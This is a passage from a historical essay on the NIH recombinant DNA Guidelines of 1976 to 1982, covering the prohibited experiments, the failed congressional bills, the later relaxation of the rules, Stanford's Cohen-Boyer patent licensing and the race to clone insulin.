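- clone DNA from the more dangerous classes of disease organisms, from tumor viruses of moderate risk, or from cells known to carry either;
- deliberately clone genes for very powerful toxins, such as botulinum toxin or snake venom;
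- use recombinant DNA to make a plant disease more severe or able to attack more species;
- give a microbe resistance to a drug, if it was not known to acquire that resistance naturally and the change could undermine the drug's use in medicine or agriculture;
- release any organism containing recombinant DNA into the environment;
- grow more than ten liters of culture if the recombinant DNA was known to make a harmful product.

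The fourth item comes directly from the antibiotic experiments in the 1974 letter but is narrower. The second item now covered animal venoms because Roy Curtiss, a microbiologist on the RAC, pointed out that the draft mentioned only toxins from microbes.

The RAC could approve an exception to the ten-liter rule for a particular experiment if the researcher used special equipment and, in Singer's summary, if the work promised a direct benefit to society. Some laboratories argued that they could contain larger volumes safely. A university geneticist could ignore the rule, but anyone hoping to manufacture a product might not be able to. The rule also gave an academic committee a say over industrial production.

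### Who checked

The head of each laboratory had the main responsibility. He or she had to judge the hazard, choose the containment, train the staff, tell them the dangers, and report serious accidents and illnesses to NIH. The institution had to appoint what the 1976 text called a biohazard committee, the forerunner of today's institutional biosafety committee, and certify every year that the facilities, procedures and training were adequate. NIH also recommended keeping minutes open to the public.

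The outside scientists who judged grant applications for NIH then assessed the hazard themselves. NIH staff would not release the money until they had a signed safety agreement. The staff of a new Office of Recombinant DNA Activities collected the paperwork, answered questions, and passed difficult cases to the RAC.

American scientists had asked for this centralized system. Fredrickson explains that they did not want local colleagues to second-guess their experiments and trusted the national panels that already judged their grants. They soon regretted the delays, especially having to get NIH's approval before changing a project already under way. The British had chosen a looser method, with a short set of minimum rules for their Genetic Manipulation Advisory Group to interpret. Singer notes that the British did not ban any type of experiment outright.

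### Rules with a grant behind them

NIH was not a regulatory agency and could not fine anyone, close a laboratory or take a researcher to court, but it could withdraw grants from grantees who broke the Guidelines. It later used this power against Martin Cline of the University of California, Los Angeles, who had treated two patients with recombinant DNA in 1980 without permission. NIH also asked journals to have authors describe their containment measures, because Fredrickson thought publication could be "a powerful force for conformity".

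This was a change from Asilomar, where the organizers had dropped the section on compliance. In 1976 NIH described voluntary compliance as high but expected it to erode, and Fredrickson later wrote that the Asilomar agreement was already "losing its hold" on scientists, so speed mattered. Converting the Guidelines into federal regulations would have taken months at least, and each later change would have required another formal procedure. Fredrickson wanted to be able to change the Guidelines quickly as evidence came in, and he promised to review them at least once a year.

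NIH issued the Guidelines before finishing the study of environmental effects that federal law required for major government actions. Fredrickson judged that waiting would leave laboratories without rules and give towns a reason to write their own. He published a draft of the study in September 1976 and the final version in October 1977. Opponents filed two lawsuits in May 1977. In one, Friends of the Earth, an environmental group, asked a court to stop all recombinant DNA research. In the other, the plaintiff tried to block an NIH experiment designed to measure the risks, and the judge ruled in March 1978 that NIH had taken the "hard look" the law demanded.

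Amending the Guidelines took much longer than Fredrickson had planned. He admits that they needed revision within six months and that he had included no procedure for revising them. This let opponents dispute both what the rules should be and how NIH could properly change them. The text barely changed until January 1979. Fredrickson also thought that the molecular biologists who wrote it should have consulted specialists in infection, who better understood how unlikely K-12 was to start an epidemic.

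The greater weakness of the rules was their limited reach, because NIH's funding gave it no authority over companies or privately funded university laboratories. On June 2, 1976, three weeks before NIH released the Guidelines, Fredrickson's staff met with industry representatives, and the drug manufacturers' association agreed to form a committee to study them. Fredrickson hoped that everyone would adopt the Guidelines voluntarily.

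### The search for a law

In July 1976 Senators Edward Kennedy of Massachusetts and Jacob Javits of New York wrote to President Gerald Ford, urging him to extend the Guidelines to all recombinant DNA research, federal and private. Public hearings in Cambridge, Massachusetts, and several other cities added to the pressure. Ford wrote to the federal agencies in September, and NIH convened a committee of all the agencies that carried out, paid for or regulated the research.

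The committee quickly got the research agencies to agree to apply the Guidelines to work they supported. By January 1977, the National Science Foundation, the Department of Defense, NASA and others had publicly said they would. The committee then examined whether any regulatory agency already had the power to cover everyone else. It concluded that none did and that extending the rules to all American laboratories would take a new law. This was awkward for the scientists, because the committee grew out of NIH's own request for help and Fredrickson had urged its creation.

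Critics welcomed the move. Science for the People's *Dealing With Experts* described recombinant DNA as no longer a matter for scientists' "self regulation" now that cabinet officials were involved. Some were wary of how the government would treat companies. Francine Simring, who questioned Fredrickson at a public meeting, praised NIH for sharing its documents but pointed to a "parenthetical opening" for industry in the committee's proposed national register of research, which would protect firms' commercial secrets.

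Senator Dale Bumpers of Arkansas and Representative Richard Ottinger of New York had already introduced the first of the 95th Congress's twelve bills on DNA research in February 1977. NIH invited leading scientists to read selected passages, including the penalties. According to Fredrickson, any indifference they still felt disappeared two weeks later at an angry public forum held by the National Academy of Sciences. Reason's *The Scientists' Faustian Bargain*, a 1977 article hostile to regulation, describes protesters led by the activist Jeremy Rifkin chanting "We shall not be cloned."

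On April 1 Kennedy, who chaired the Senate's health subcommittee, introduced the administration's bill, which drew on the agencies' recommendations. He then rewrote it. According to Reason, his version would have created a commission to license laboratories, with inspectors and fines of up to $10,000 a day. NIH would have lost control of the rules, and scientists would have answered to a regulator with no duty to promote their work.

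### How the bills died

Researchers responded with a much larger campaign than the one they had mounted for the 1974 pause. In April 1977, Curtiss, who had insisted on strict rules in 1976, wrote to Fredrickson to argue for looser ones and circulated many copies of the letter. In June, 137 participants at the Gordon Conference, the meeting that had started the public debate four years earlier, signed a letter to Congress opposing the Kennedy bill. Scientists told legislators that new evidence showed the work was much safer than they had feared.

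The Harvard Crimson's *Gene Envy* (1977) reported in October that this campaign had led Kennedy to back away from his own bill. The student newspaper's writer, who sided firmly with the critics, also described pressure inside Harvard's biology department. Ursula Goodenough, an associate professor, had dropped out of the controversy because, she said, "all of us were feeling very pressured." One remark doesn't show how many scientists kept quiet, but it is a reason for caution in treating the Gordon letter as the view of the whole field.

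The main House bill came from Paul Rogers of Florida, and the hardest question was whether a federal law should override stricter state and local rules. Walter Sullivan, in *Legislative the Laboratories*, reported in 1977 that scientists feared a law that would leave local governments free to impose harsher limits or ban the research. Many supporters of regulation wanted to protect that freedom, so people who agreed that Congress should act disagreed about the law's purpose.

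According to *Red Tape and DNA* in The Harvard Crimson, Harvard supported Rogers's bill in 1978 while it contained strong language on federal standards, then withdrew its support when an amendment weakened that language. Harley Staggers of West Virginia, a senior member of the House committee handling the bill, then asked a Harvard lobbyist to draft a replacement. Congressional staff said the draft contained procedural errors, and Rogers produced another version. None of the twelve bills became law.

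### Two explanations

Fredrickson and the historian Susan Wright agree that scientists lobbied hard and that the lobbying worked. They disagree about what it was.

Fredrickson saw the scientists' opposition to the bills as a reasonable defense against an overreaction. In his view, they had acted honorably by pausing when they could not measure the risk, and others had exploited their caution. He objected to "medieval features" in the first bills, which kept returning as later versions passed through the committees. By his account, legislators became less enthusiastic as scientists and their organizations made their case during 1977 and 1978.

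Wright takes a more critical view in *Molecular Politics*. She titles her chapter on the bills "Derailing Legislation" and analyzes biomedical research as an "affected industry", one that organizes against rules that would constrain it. She also treats risk assessment as political and puts "new evidence" in quotation marks. In her account, Congress responded to the power of the research community and its allies as well as to the experimental findings.

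Harvard's record strongly supports Wright's reading. The university wanted a federal law when the law would restrain the city of Cambridge, and lost interest when it would not. That change had little to do with whether K-12 bacteria can survive in the gut. Wright's reading also explains why Congress passed no law when it could have passed a mild one. The agencies had asked for a law because nobody could compel private companies to follow the rules, and no experiment on bacteria could change that.

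Still, better evidence that the organisms were safe was a legitimate reason to worry less about laboratories outside the rules. Scientists with an interest in the outcome supplied the evidence, but that does not make it wrong. The industry comparison also fits NIH poorly, because the agencies' own committee had recommended legislation. Most likely, the evidence weakened the case for urgent action, while the lobbying and the dispute over local rules made each bill hard to pass. Fredrickson's account leaves out too much about the lobbying and the dispute.

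### A wider committee in place of a law

The administration meanwhile made the existing system more acceptable to its critics. The RAC proposed a full revision of the Guidelines in September 1977, and Fredrickson held another public hearing that December. The draft then went to Joseph Califano, the Secretary of Health, Education, and Welfare, whose department included NIH, and his staff closely examined its legal and administrative aspects. Califano published the proposal in July 1978 and had his chief lawyer, Peter Libassi, chair another hearing in September. Officials reviewed 170 letters and met separately with environmentalists, drug companies and members of local safety committees.

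The main concession was to change the RAC's membership and role. Until then it had been made up mostly of scientists, and Fredrickson had consulted his own advisory committee for broader opinion. In 1976 the RAC's only member from outside the sciences was Emmette Redford, a professor of government at the University of Texas, whom the scientists had asked for on their own initiative. Califano's department now added more members of the public and made the RAC responsible for both technical and policy questions. The Secretary, rather than the NIH director, would choose its members.

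LeRoy Walters, who served three terms on the RAC, calls this an implicit "new social compact" in his foreword to Fredrickson's memoir. The widened committee could remain the main overseer of the research, and Congress did not replace it with a regulator. Neither side signed such a bargain, and Califano might have widened the RAC even without a bill. But the timing and the result support Walters. By giving up their near monopoly on the committee, scientists kept the rules inside an agency that understood and funded their work.

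Walters thinks that in principle one body should not both fund research and police it, but that the arrangement worked in this case because most of the money was federal, the RAC met in public, and Fredrickson supported the committee without interfering in its decisions. Those conditions were partly luck, since another director might have left the subject to Congress. Fredrickson estimated that recombinant DNA took up at least half of his time from 1976 to 1978.

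The new Guidelines took effect on January 2, 1979. They included a procedure for amending or even abolishing the rules, which gave NIH the flexibility that Fredrickson had wanted in 1976.

The Guidelines still did not cover private companies. Califano asked the FDA, the EPA and other regulators to use their existing powers to extend the Guidelines to industry, and Fredrickson thought this a promising alternative to a new law. He also saw an obstacle, because the RAC met in public and NIH had only a limited ability to keep companies' plans secret. The Congressional Research Service (1982), which advises Congress, still described the rules as enforceable only on researchers who took federal money.

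## Why were the rules relaxed between 1978 and 1982, and who pushed for it?

The new procedure for amending the Guidelines took effect in January 1979. By August 1982 NIH had used it to publish thirteen notices of changes, and most American researchers could do recombinant DNA work without notifying NIH. In 1975 and 1976 biologists had accepted strict rules because they could not measure the risk. Many of those biologists now pressed NIH to loosen the rules, and two of the Asilomar organizers wanted to make them voluntary.

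### What changed, and for how many experiments

Fredrickson described the Guidelines as "practically frozen" from 1976 until the end of 1978. Yet by 1978 American scientists had carried out more than 250 investigations in which they joined DNA and copied it in cells. Califano's department was preparing to release the revised text that December.

*Development of the National Institutes of Health Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research* (Talbot, 1983), a history by an NIH official, lists the main changes in the 1978 revision. NIH lowered the containment levels for most experiments and exempted the least hazardous classes. It put outsiders on the local committees as well as on the Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee (RAC). Anyone could now propose a change to the guidelines. NIH would publish the proposal at least 30 days before a RAC meeting, the RAC would debate it in public and vote, and the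 NIH director would decide. Every change had to present "no significant risk to health or the environment", so in principle the people who wanted a looser rule had to make the case for it.

Under the 1976 rules, a local committee and NIH both had to review every permitted experiment before it began. Three sources give figures for how much research each later step freed from restrictions: Johnson (1982), *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines*, a brief for Congress; *Impacts of Applied Genetics*, a 1981 report by the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), which advised Congress; and a later National Academies publication.

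| Date | What NIH changed | Share of experiments |
|---|---|---|
| December 1978 | Lower containment in general; some classes exempt; no NIH review before most experiments begin | "Most" escape advance review by NIH |
| January 1980 | Lower containment for some work in *E. coli* K-12; researchers notify a local committee instead of filing with NIH | About 80 percent no longer need to file |
| November 1980 | No federal registration or review where the Guidelines already name a containment level | About 97 percent |
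| July 1981 | Exemption for work in K-12 and a few other hosts | K-12 alone accounts for about 80 percent of studies |
| April 1982 | Simpler text, with advance review only for certain experiments | Nearly 90 percent exempt by a later count |

Until 1980, institutions filed memoranda with NIH describing experiments and certifying that they followed the Guidelines. NIH staff could compare these memoranda and notice when two local committees interpreted the same rule differently, or when a laboratory was breaking a rule. After the filings ended in November 1980, staff relied mainly on institutions to report their own significant violations and accidents. OTA concluded that almost no central oversight remained.

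OTA also reported that researchers could do about 85 percent of permitted experiments at the lowest containment levels. But 97 percent no longer went through federal review, so only local committees reviewed at least 12 percent of experiments that, by NIH's own standards, needed more than minimal precautions.

According to Johnson, the July 1981 exemption began with a letter from representatives of those local committees. By then NIH was also treating the subject as less important. In June 1981 it moved final authority over RAC proposals from its director to the head of one of its institutes.

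### What the new evidence could show

For a laboratory accident to become an epidemic, a bacterium would have to survive outside the laboratory or pass its added DNA to a microbe that could. The added DNA would then have to do something harmful. Between 1975 and 1979, researchers produced evidence of varying strength on each of these steps.

Feeding studies tested whether K-12 could survive in the human gut. Volunteers swallowed a culture of K-12 with a recognizable trait, such as drug resistance, and researchers counted the marked bacteria in their stools until no more appeared. Anderson and Smith had already done studies of this kind before Asilomar. K-12 generally vanished within days. The weakened strains were even less likely to survive because, as Talbot explains, geneticists had made them dependent on nutrients that are scarce in nature and sensitive to sunlight and to the bile acids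 in the gut. A feeding study covers billions of bacteria but only a handful of people, usually healthy ones, so it provides little evidence about people taking antibiotics. NIH was worried enough about that case to keep such people from doing the lab work.

In June 1977 NIH held a workshop in Falmouth, Massachusetts, where it asked specialists in infection whether added DNA could turn K-12 into a dangerous organism, a different question from the one the feeding studies addressed. Talbot reports their consensus that K-12 is harmless and that nobody could make it a pathogen by inserting recombinant DNA. One reason to believe them is that a bacterium has thousands of genes, and an experiment usually adds one gene or less.

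The workshop supplied expertise that had been missing when the 1976 rules were written. But its conclusion was an expert judgment about one strain, and it did not settle whether K-12 might transfer a plasmid to a hardier relative before dying. The RAC's proposal for looser rules appeared in September 1977, but the workshop's papers did not come out in a journal until May 1978, so for eight months the public had the conclusion without the papers behind it.

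The discovery of introns in 1977 helped those who wanted looser rules. Introns are stretches of DNA that do not code for protein, and they interrupt many genes of animals and other higher organisms. An animal cell cuts the matching stretches out of its RNA copy of a gene before it makes the protein, but bacteria lack the machinery to do this. A random piece of chicken or human DNA in *E. coli* would therefore rarely yield a working protein. Shotgun experiments had been treated strictly for fear that a bacterium might accidentally start making a hormone in someone's gut, and the discovery greatly weakened that fear.

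Introns do not prevent bacteria from making an animal protein if a researcher wants them to. She can build the gene chemically without introns, or copy it from RNA after the animal cell has removed them. By 1979, scientists had used a chemically made gene to get bacteria to produce human insulin. Bacterial toxin genes generally have no introns. The discovery of introns therefore justified relaxing the rules on random animal DNA much more than the rules on toxins.

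Recombinant DNA work had itself helped reveal introns. This fits a complaint in the preface to Fredrickson's memoir that the Asilomar rules "paradoxically hobbled determination of the actual risks".

Wallace Rowe and Malcolm Martin of NIH ran the most direct test by deliberately trying to create the feared hazard. They put DNA from polyoma, a virus that causes tumors in rodents, into K-12 and gave the bacteria to mice, which catch the virus easily. Opponents had tried to stop the study in court. Mice that swallowed the bacteria did not become infected.

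In *Biological activity of polyoma viral DNA in mice and hamsters* (1979), Israel, Chan and colleagues, from the same group, tested the viral DNA on its own, outside bacteria. When injected into mice, it was 10,000 to 100,000 times less efficient at starting an infection than whole virus particles. It was still potent, with an average infective dose between a thousandth and a ten-thousandth of a microgram. Yet mice that ate microgram amounts, at least about a thousand times that dose, stayed free of infection.

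These results made it hard to argue that putting a virus's DNA into K-12 was more dangerous than handling the virus itself, which laboratories already did. But the experiments covered only one virus and one kind of bacterium, and they could not show what a toxin gene or a hormone gene would do. The polyoma papers also came out after the RAC had proposed lower containment in September 1977 and NIH had adopted it in December 1978. NIH did not propose a formal program of risk assessment until April 1979. Talbot writes that such experiments supported the changes "in part".

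Scientists also pointed to their safety record. Alexander Rich, a biophysicist at MIT, said there had been between 100,000 and a million recombinant DNA experiments worldwide without, as a colleague put it, "a sniffle". This is good evidence that the work was safe as researchers did it, which for years meant under containment, but weaker evidence that it would be safe without containment. Also, no one would necessarily have traced a mild illness to a laboratory. OTA knew of three violations of the Guidelines by 1981, none of which threatened anyone's health, and conceded that the low number might mean either good compliance or poor detection.

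### The proposal for a voluntary code

The December 1978 revision did not satisfy the scientists for long. By early 1979 Maxine Singer, who had helped raise the alarm in 1973, was worried that NIH was loosening the rules too slowly and that the RAC was starting to resemble a "ponderous" regulatory agency.

Berg went further, telling Baltimore in July 1980 that he favored dissolving the RAC and the NIH office that served it. He preferred the kind of advice the Centers for Disease Control published for people who handled dangerous microbes. In 1975, as Peterson recounts, he had been among the scientists who attacked an early RAC draft for diluting the Asilomar agreement. Now he thought the danger had turned out to be imaginary, while the system used up the time of NIH staff, committee members and researchers. By the following spring he thought science had more to fear from government intrusion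 than from recombinant DNA.

Baltimore and Allan Campbell, a bacterial geneticist, put a formal proposal before the RAC on April 23, 1981. According to Johnson, the Guidelines would become a voluntary code of laboratory practice, with no penalties for ignoring it. Most experiments would move to lower physical containment, but the list of prohibited experiments would stay. Berg had wanted to abolish the RAC, but the proposal did not call for that. Walters reports that NIH also faced serious proposals to abolish the committee in 1980 and 1981. Among the other Asilomar organizers, Berg strongly supported the voluntary code. Singer's 1979 complaint about pace was not an endorsement of it.

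They had a reasonable case. Laboratories that worked with tumor viruses and known pathogens relied mostly on advice and their institutions' sense of responsibility, and it was odd to treat recombinant DNA more strictly once evidence suggested it was less dangerous. But the burden was fairly small by then. In the same month, OTA reported that fewer than 15 percent of permitted experiments needed advance approval even from a local committee, and it called the Guidelines "nonburdensome".

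OTA also gave an example of a danger that advance review had caught. One applicant did not mention that the species supplying the DNA could make a potent nerve poison. A RAC member who happened to know the species told the committee, which rejected the application. Under a voluntary code, the researcher could have gone ahead without asking.

The RAC sent the Baltimore–Campbell proposal to a working group chaired by Susan Gottesman, a molecular biologist at NIH. The group met in June and July 1981 and refused to make the rules voluntary, though it agreed to drop the detailed requirements for who sat on local committees. In September Baltimore proposed a compromise, which the RAC amended and published for comment in December. This version would still have made the Guidelines voluntary, and it would have replaced the prohibitions with warnings against cloning toxin genes or giving organisms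 new drug resistance.

Gottesman had her alternative published three days later. Under it, institutions that took NIH money would still have to obey the Guidelines, and certain experiments would still need advance approval from NIH or a local committee. In February 1982 the RAC chose her version 17 to 3, and NIH issued it on April 21.

Fredrickson, who had left NIH by then, and Ray Thornton, a former congressman who chaired the RAC, had argued for this middle course. They wanted to keep relaxing the rules but keep the RAC, because it gave scientists expert advice and reassured the public. The supporters of a voluntary code lost the vote and failed to separate the rules from NIH funding, but they already had most of the practical freedom they wanted because NIH had exempted K-12 the previous summer. In June 1982 the RAC also declined to add a ban on using recombinant DNA to make biological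 weapons, a subject the Asilomar organizers had kept off their agenda. Its members thought the 1972 treaty already covered it.

### Evidence, freedom or competition?

Talbot, Fredrickson and Walters all attribute the relaxation mainly to evidence. Wright's *Molecular Politics* again puts more weight on interests. In the chapter "Defusing the Controversy", she treats the Falmouth workshop as a case study in how a technical dispute gets closed and how the winning view then gains legitimacy.

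The order in which NIH relaxed the rules doesn't show whether evidence or researchers' convenience drove the change. NIH relaxed the rules on E. coli K-12 first and furthest, which is what the evidence supported. But about four in five studies used K-12, so researchers seeking their own convenience would have started there too.

The scientists' wish to run their own affairs explains the end of the filings with NIH better than the laboratory results do. Evidence that K-12 is harmless is a good reason to let people work with it on an open bench, but not to stop collecting a form about the riskier experiments, which still required a filing after January 1980. A register would have meant some paperwork for researchers, but it would have helped NIH check whether its optimism was justified. For much this reason, OTA suggested that Congress could require federal monitoring of all recombinant DNA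 work for a limited number of years.

Fredrickson gives some support to this reading, although he thought the scientists had behaved well. He wrote in 1991 that researchers' shared belief in their right to regulate themselves was the "central dramatic theme" of the controversy. Some had never accepted the rules. OTA quotes a science writer who spent three months in a university laboratory in 1976, before the Falmouth conference and the discovery of introns, and found that among the young researchers it seemed "almost chic not to know the NIH rules".

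Commercial and international competition is the weakest explanation for why the relaxation began. The RAC proposed its first major loosening in September 1977, when few people outside the field were thinking about products. Competition explains the later steps better. In June 1980 the US Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that inventors could patent genetically engineered organisms, and by then, as Peterson notes, newspapers were writing less about disasters and more about medicines. But when OTA looked for evidence that the Guidelines had hurt American companies abroad, it called what it found "scanty": two European groups had gained about a year's head start on hepatitis B while NIH prohibited cloning the virus, some European firms could use bacteria that Americans could not, and some drug companies had lost time building better laboratories.

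Walters thinks that several industrialized countries relaxed their rules roughly in parallel with the United States. If so, purely American causes, such as the lobbying of Congress or the personality of one NIH director, cannot fully explain the change. But the parallel doesn't show whether evidence or competition drove it, because either would have led countries to relax their rules at about the same time. Researchers everywhere read the same journals, and no government wanted its laboratories to be the only ones waiting. The countries were also not independent cases. Another National Academies publication points out that some had adopted the NIH Guidelines or modified versions of them, and a country that borrows its rules is likely to borrow the amendments too. Britain is a better comparison because it wrote its own rules, and it loosened them as well. That makes it harder to see the relaxation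 as simply the work of an American scientific lobby, although British scientists had the same reasons to want fewer restrictions.

On balance, the evidence made it reasonable to lower the containment levels, and would probably have led to lower levels whoever was in charge. The scientists' desire for autonomy explains why NIH's oversight shrank faster than the precautions did. Competition may have sped up the relaxation after 1980.

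Baskin, Gatter and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Regulation of Science*, present the first Guidelines as a success for self-regulation and credit the scientists' unusual openness to other disciplines, the press and the public. That credit is fair for 1974 to 1976, but by 1981 some of the same scientists wanted to abolish the compulsory system in which much of the discussion with outsiders took place. The RAC, whose membership Califano had broadened, kept the system compulsory. In September 1980 only nine of its 24 members were specialists in molecular biology or related fields, and eight came from law, public policy, the environment or health.

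### What the delay cost

In his foreword to Fredrickson's memoir, Walters estimates that Asilomar and the RAC delayed recombinant DNA research by two or three years at most, and he considers part of that delay a prudent response to reasonable fears. Walters had helped run the system, and he offers the figure as an impression rather than a calculation.

The rules also affected researchers very differently, which an average does not show. Researchers who wanted to move genes between bacteria that already exchanged them could work in an ordinary laboratory throughout, while those who wanted to clone unsorted monkey DNA and had no access to a maximum-security laboratory may have waited almost four years after Asilomar.

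Walters thinks the main problem was the lack of any clear process for revising the 1976 rules, not their strictness. Without one, even a proposal to change the text could look like an attempt to violate an "unchanging (or unchangeable) code". He suspects that an activist Secretary and a Congress ready to create a new regulator slowed things further. Fredrickson agrees about the missing procedure but says the legal review in Califano's department added only "a few weeks". That seems low, since the RAC delivered its revision in September 1977 and the new rules took effect fifteen months later. Extra meetings on viruses and plant diseases took some of that time, but Fredrickson himself says the revision met more difficulties in departmental clearance than the original had.

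## Did companies follow rules that did not bind them?

The long revision of the NIH Guidelines in 1977 and 1978 delayed researchers who took federal money. Private companies could have ignored both the old and the new rules, because NIH had no grants to take away from them and no authority to inspect them. Commercial interest in recombinant DNA was older than the rules, and critics thought it would undermine them. The Coalition for Responsible Genetics, a group backed by environmentalists and some well-known scientists, protested under a sign that read "public debate before private profit".

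### A patent application during the pause

In May 1974 the *New York Times* reported that John Morrow's frog gene experiment might lead to bacteria that made insulin for diabetics. Niels Reimers, whose office licensed Stanford's inventions to industry, read the article and telephoned Stanley Cohen. In an oral history, *Stanford's Office of Technology Licensing and the Cohen/Boyer Cloning Patents*, Reimers (1998) recalled that Cohen wanted "no patents". Reimers told him that no company would pay to develop a drug without some protection from competitors, and that Stanford could use a license to make companies follow safety guidelines. Cohen agreed. If Reimers remembered the call correctly, he was using safety as an argument for patenting two months before the Berg letter appeared.

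Cohen gave Stanford a formal description of the invention on June 24, 1974, and a month later he and Boyer signed the Berg letter. American law gave inventors one year after publication to apply for a patent. The first paper on the method had come out in November 1973, and Stanford filed a week before the deadline.

Morrow and Robert Helling, who co-authored the early cloning papers, refused to sign statements that they were not inventors. In a letter that Yi quotes, Morrow asked Cohen and Boyer how they could patent work "funded mainly by the NIH". Cohen answered such complaints by saying that a university should get the money from publicly funded research, since otherwise private businesses would.

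Two weeks before Asilomar, Stanford administrators and biochemists met in Berg's office to discuss how it would look if the university filed a patent while advising everyone else to "go slow". They considered dropping the patent or giving it to an outside body that managed inventions for universities, but Stanford kept it. Few participants at Asilomar knew much about the application. Helling asked Cohen about it there and said Cohen refused to discuss it. The reporter from *Rolling Stone* described one man at the conference as hiding behind his hat "like a newly busted big-time mobster", and Cohen later admitted he was that man.

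### Could a license enforce the Guidelines?

Cohen had to defend the patent in public in June 1976, when someone at an MIT symposium asked whether anyone was patenting DNA cloning. Baltimore, who was chairing the session, invited him to reply. Cohen said that Stanford intended to require its industrial licensees to follow the NIH Guidelines.

Stanford's own planning was more cautious. A month earlier, in the confidential draft *Licensing Plan*, Reimers (1976) had argued that licensing might discourage some dangerous work, because no prudent company would develop a product it might have no right to sell. But he also wrote that Stanford could not "legislate morality" through a license or prevent a licensee's accident. He thought it reasonable to ask companies to say that they understood the hazards and would take suitable precautions. He also discussed a "public relations hazard". If someone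 released a dangerous microbe, the public might blame the universities for profiting from the technique, even if the license had nothing to do with the accident.

Stanford asked NIH in June 1976 whether it should treat recombinant DNA patents differently from others. That September, NIH wrote to scientists, companies and public representatives for their views. The answers appear in NIH's *The Patenting of Recombinant DNA Research Inventions Developed Under DHEW Support* (1977). DHEW was the department that included NIH. Most respondents favored using patents to extend the Guidelines to industry. Companies had reservations about making compliance compulsory, though most could accept it. Several pointed out that using patents this way could only be a stopgap until Congress or a regulator acted, and NIH agreed that patents were no adequate substitute for legislation. Four members of the RAC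 wanted universities to hand such inventions to the government, which could then set the conditions itself.

In January 1977 the Commerce Department published an order to speed up patents on recombinant DNA inventions. Members of Congress objected, and Califano asked the Secretary of Commerce to withdraw the order until the agencies had reviewed the matter.

NIH announced its decision in March 1978. Fredrickson (1978) explained in *Statement on Patent Policy*, testimony to a Senate subcommittee, that universities could keep patenting these inventions under their existing agreements with the department, but that the agreements should require every licensee to meet the containment standards when making or using recombinant DNA.

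Licensing seemed to offer the power over industry that NIH lacked. Reimers recalled that his first version of the license required companies to follow the Guidelines and to send NIH evidence of compliance. NIH did not want to become an enforcement agency, so Stanford softened the clause. As he remembered it, the final version said that companies would "make efforts to follow the safety guidelines, or something like that".

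Even a stronger clause would have come too late. The strict rules were in force from 1976 to 1978, but the Patent Office did not issue the first Cohen–Boyer patent until December 2, 1980, and Stanford began seeking licensees in 1981. By the time large numbers of companies signed, in December 1981, NIH had exempted most work in *E. coli* K-12. The Asilomar participants had also mostly worried about research, and as NIH understood the law, anyone could use a patented method for research without a license. Stanford's licenses earned the two universities a great deal of money but did almost nothing to enforce the Guidelines.

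### The race for the insulin gene

Insulin was an obvious first product, because diabetics already bought it and companies had to extract it from animals. Several groups set out to clone the human gene. The 1976 rules required the same precautions for human DNA as for monkey DNA, which in practice meant a P4 laboratory. The competitors dealt with this requirement in very different ways.

Howard Goodman's laboratory at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) started with the rat insulin gene. Rat DNA needed less containment than human DNA, but researchers still had to use a carrier that NIH had certified. Axel Ullrich, a postdoctoral fellow, obtained a plasmid called pBR322 from Boyer's laboratory. According to Yi, Ullrich believed the plasmid was "approved" and did not know that NIH had yet to "certify" it, a separate step. He used it from January 16 to March 3, 1977, and produced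 bacteria that carried rat DNA. On February 4 the UCSF scientists found out they were breaking the rules. They kept working with the clones and showed that one contained insulin sequences, but eventually destroyed them.

The laboratory then published a rat insulin experiment in *Science*, using a different plasmid that NIH had certified. It had completed the experiment only three weeks after the certification. Some people suspected that the work had not happened as the paper described. Yi reports this suspicion but does not determine whether it was correct.

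The breach became public after a rumor spread in 1977 about a California laboratory and a bacterial virus that nobody could kill. The rumor exaggerated the facts, but UCSF administrators looked into it and a reporter telephoned Boyer. Ullrich's mistake probably endangered no one, but the decision to go on after February 4 is harder to excuse. It also fits the atmosphere in the building. The science writer who found it "almost chic" among young researchers not to know the NIH rules had spent her three months in Boyer's laboratory. David Martin, a UCSF microbiologist, told *Science* that "capitalism sticking its nose into the lab" had soured relations between colleagues.

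Walter Gilbert at Harvard also needed a P4 laboratory to work on human insulin, but the city of Cambridge had banned P4 work. He had helped to found the company Biogen in 1978. *Asilomar Goes Underground* (Scheffler 2025), a history of the Boston area's biotechnology industry, describes how his connections through Biogen got him into Porton Down, the British center for research on biological warfare. Scheffler treats Biogen's early strategy of spreading laboratories over several countries as evasion on a global scale. That fairly describes how the company avoided local politics, but Gilbert's group also went to great trouble to find the P4 laboratory that the Guidelines required. By Yi's account, the group got no further at Porton Down than rat genes.

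Genentech avoided the need for a P4 laboratory by using a synthetic insulin gene. Boyer and Robert Swanson, a young venture capitalist, founded the company in April 1976. Its first $100,000 of venture capital paid for work on insulin in Boyer's university laboratory. Boyer did not want to work in a P4 laboratory and had seen what a breach of the rules could do to a project, so in February 1977 he arranged for Arthur Riggs and Keiichi Itakura, two chemists at the City of Hope Hospital near Los Angeles, to build the gene chemically.

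Synthetic genes avoided the strictest rules, which were meant to prevent researchers from copying a hidden virus along with the wanted gene. Chemists knew the amino acid sequence of human insulin, so they could work out a DNA sequence that would code for it and assemble it in a test tube. The finished gene contained only what they had put there. Genentech and its partners tried the method on a smaller hormone, somatostatin, and announced their success in December 1977. They had bacteria making human insulin by September 1978, and the drug company Eli Lilly signed a contract with them.

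Riggs later said that the controversy "actually influenced a change in the plan". Yi argues that the race might have ended differently without Asilomar. This is plausible, though synthetic genes were also attractive because they had no introns and gave Riggs and Itakura patents that became fundamental to the industry. Genentech's choice was an intended effect of the containment levels rather than a loophole, since the levels existed to make risky methods slower than safe ones. They had this effect even though they did not formally cover the company.

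The one documented breach in the insulin race came from a university laboratory that had to follow the rules. Commercial pressure may have contributed, but it affected universities as well as companies.

### Companies before the RAC

Once Genentech and Lilly had the right bacteria, they needed to grow them in large volumes. Academic researchers usually worked with less than 10 liters of culture. A pilot plant needed at least ten times as much, and a drug factory needed thousands of liters. Both volumes exceeded the Guidelines' 10-liter limit, though the RAC could grant exceptions.

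No law required companies to submit proposals to the RAC, but some did. LeRoy Walters, in his foreword to Fredrickson's memoir, writes that in 1980 and early 1981 the committee took on a "quasi-regulatory role" toward industry. It reviewed proposals from companies such as Genentech and Eli Lilly and wrote safety guidance for large-scale production. Fredrickson urged the members to accept this work as a public service until other agencies, chiefly the FDA, could build their own expertise.

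Critics tolerated the RAC largely because it worked in the open, but a company's submission might describe a manufacturing process that its rivals would want to see. For the first time, RAC members had to decide whether to close meetings to the public, which would weaken the committee's claim to public trust. NIH, as Fredrickson acknowledged, had only limited power to protect companies' confidential information, so companies that volunteered took some commercial risk.

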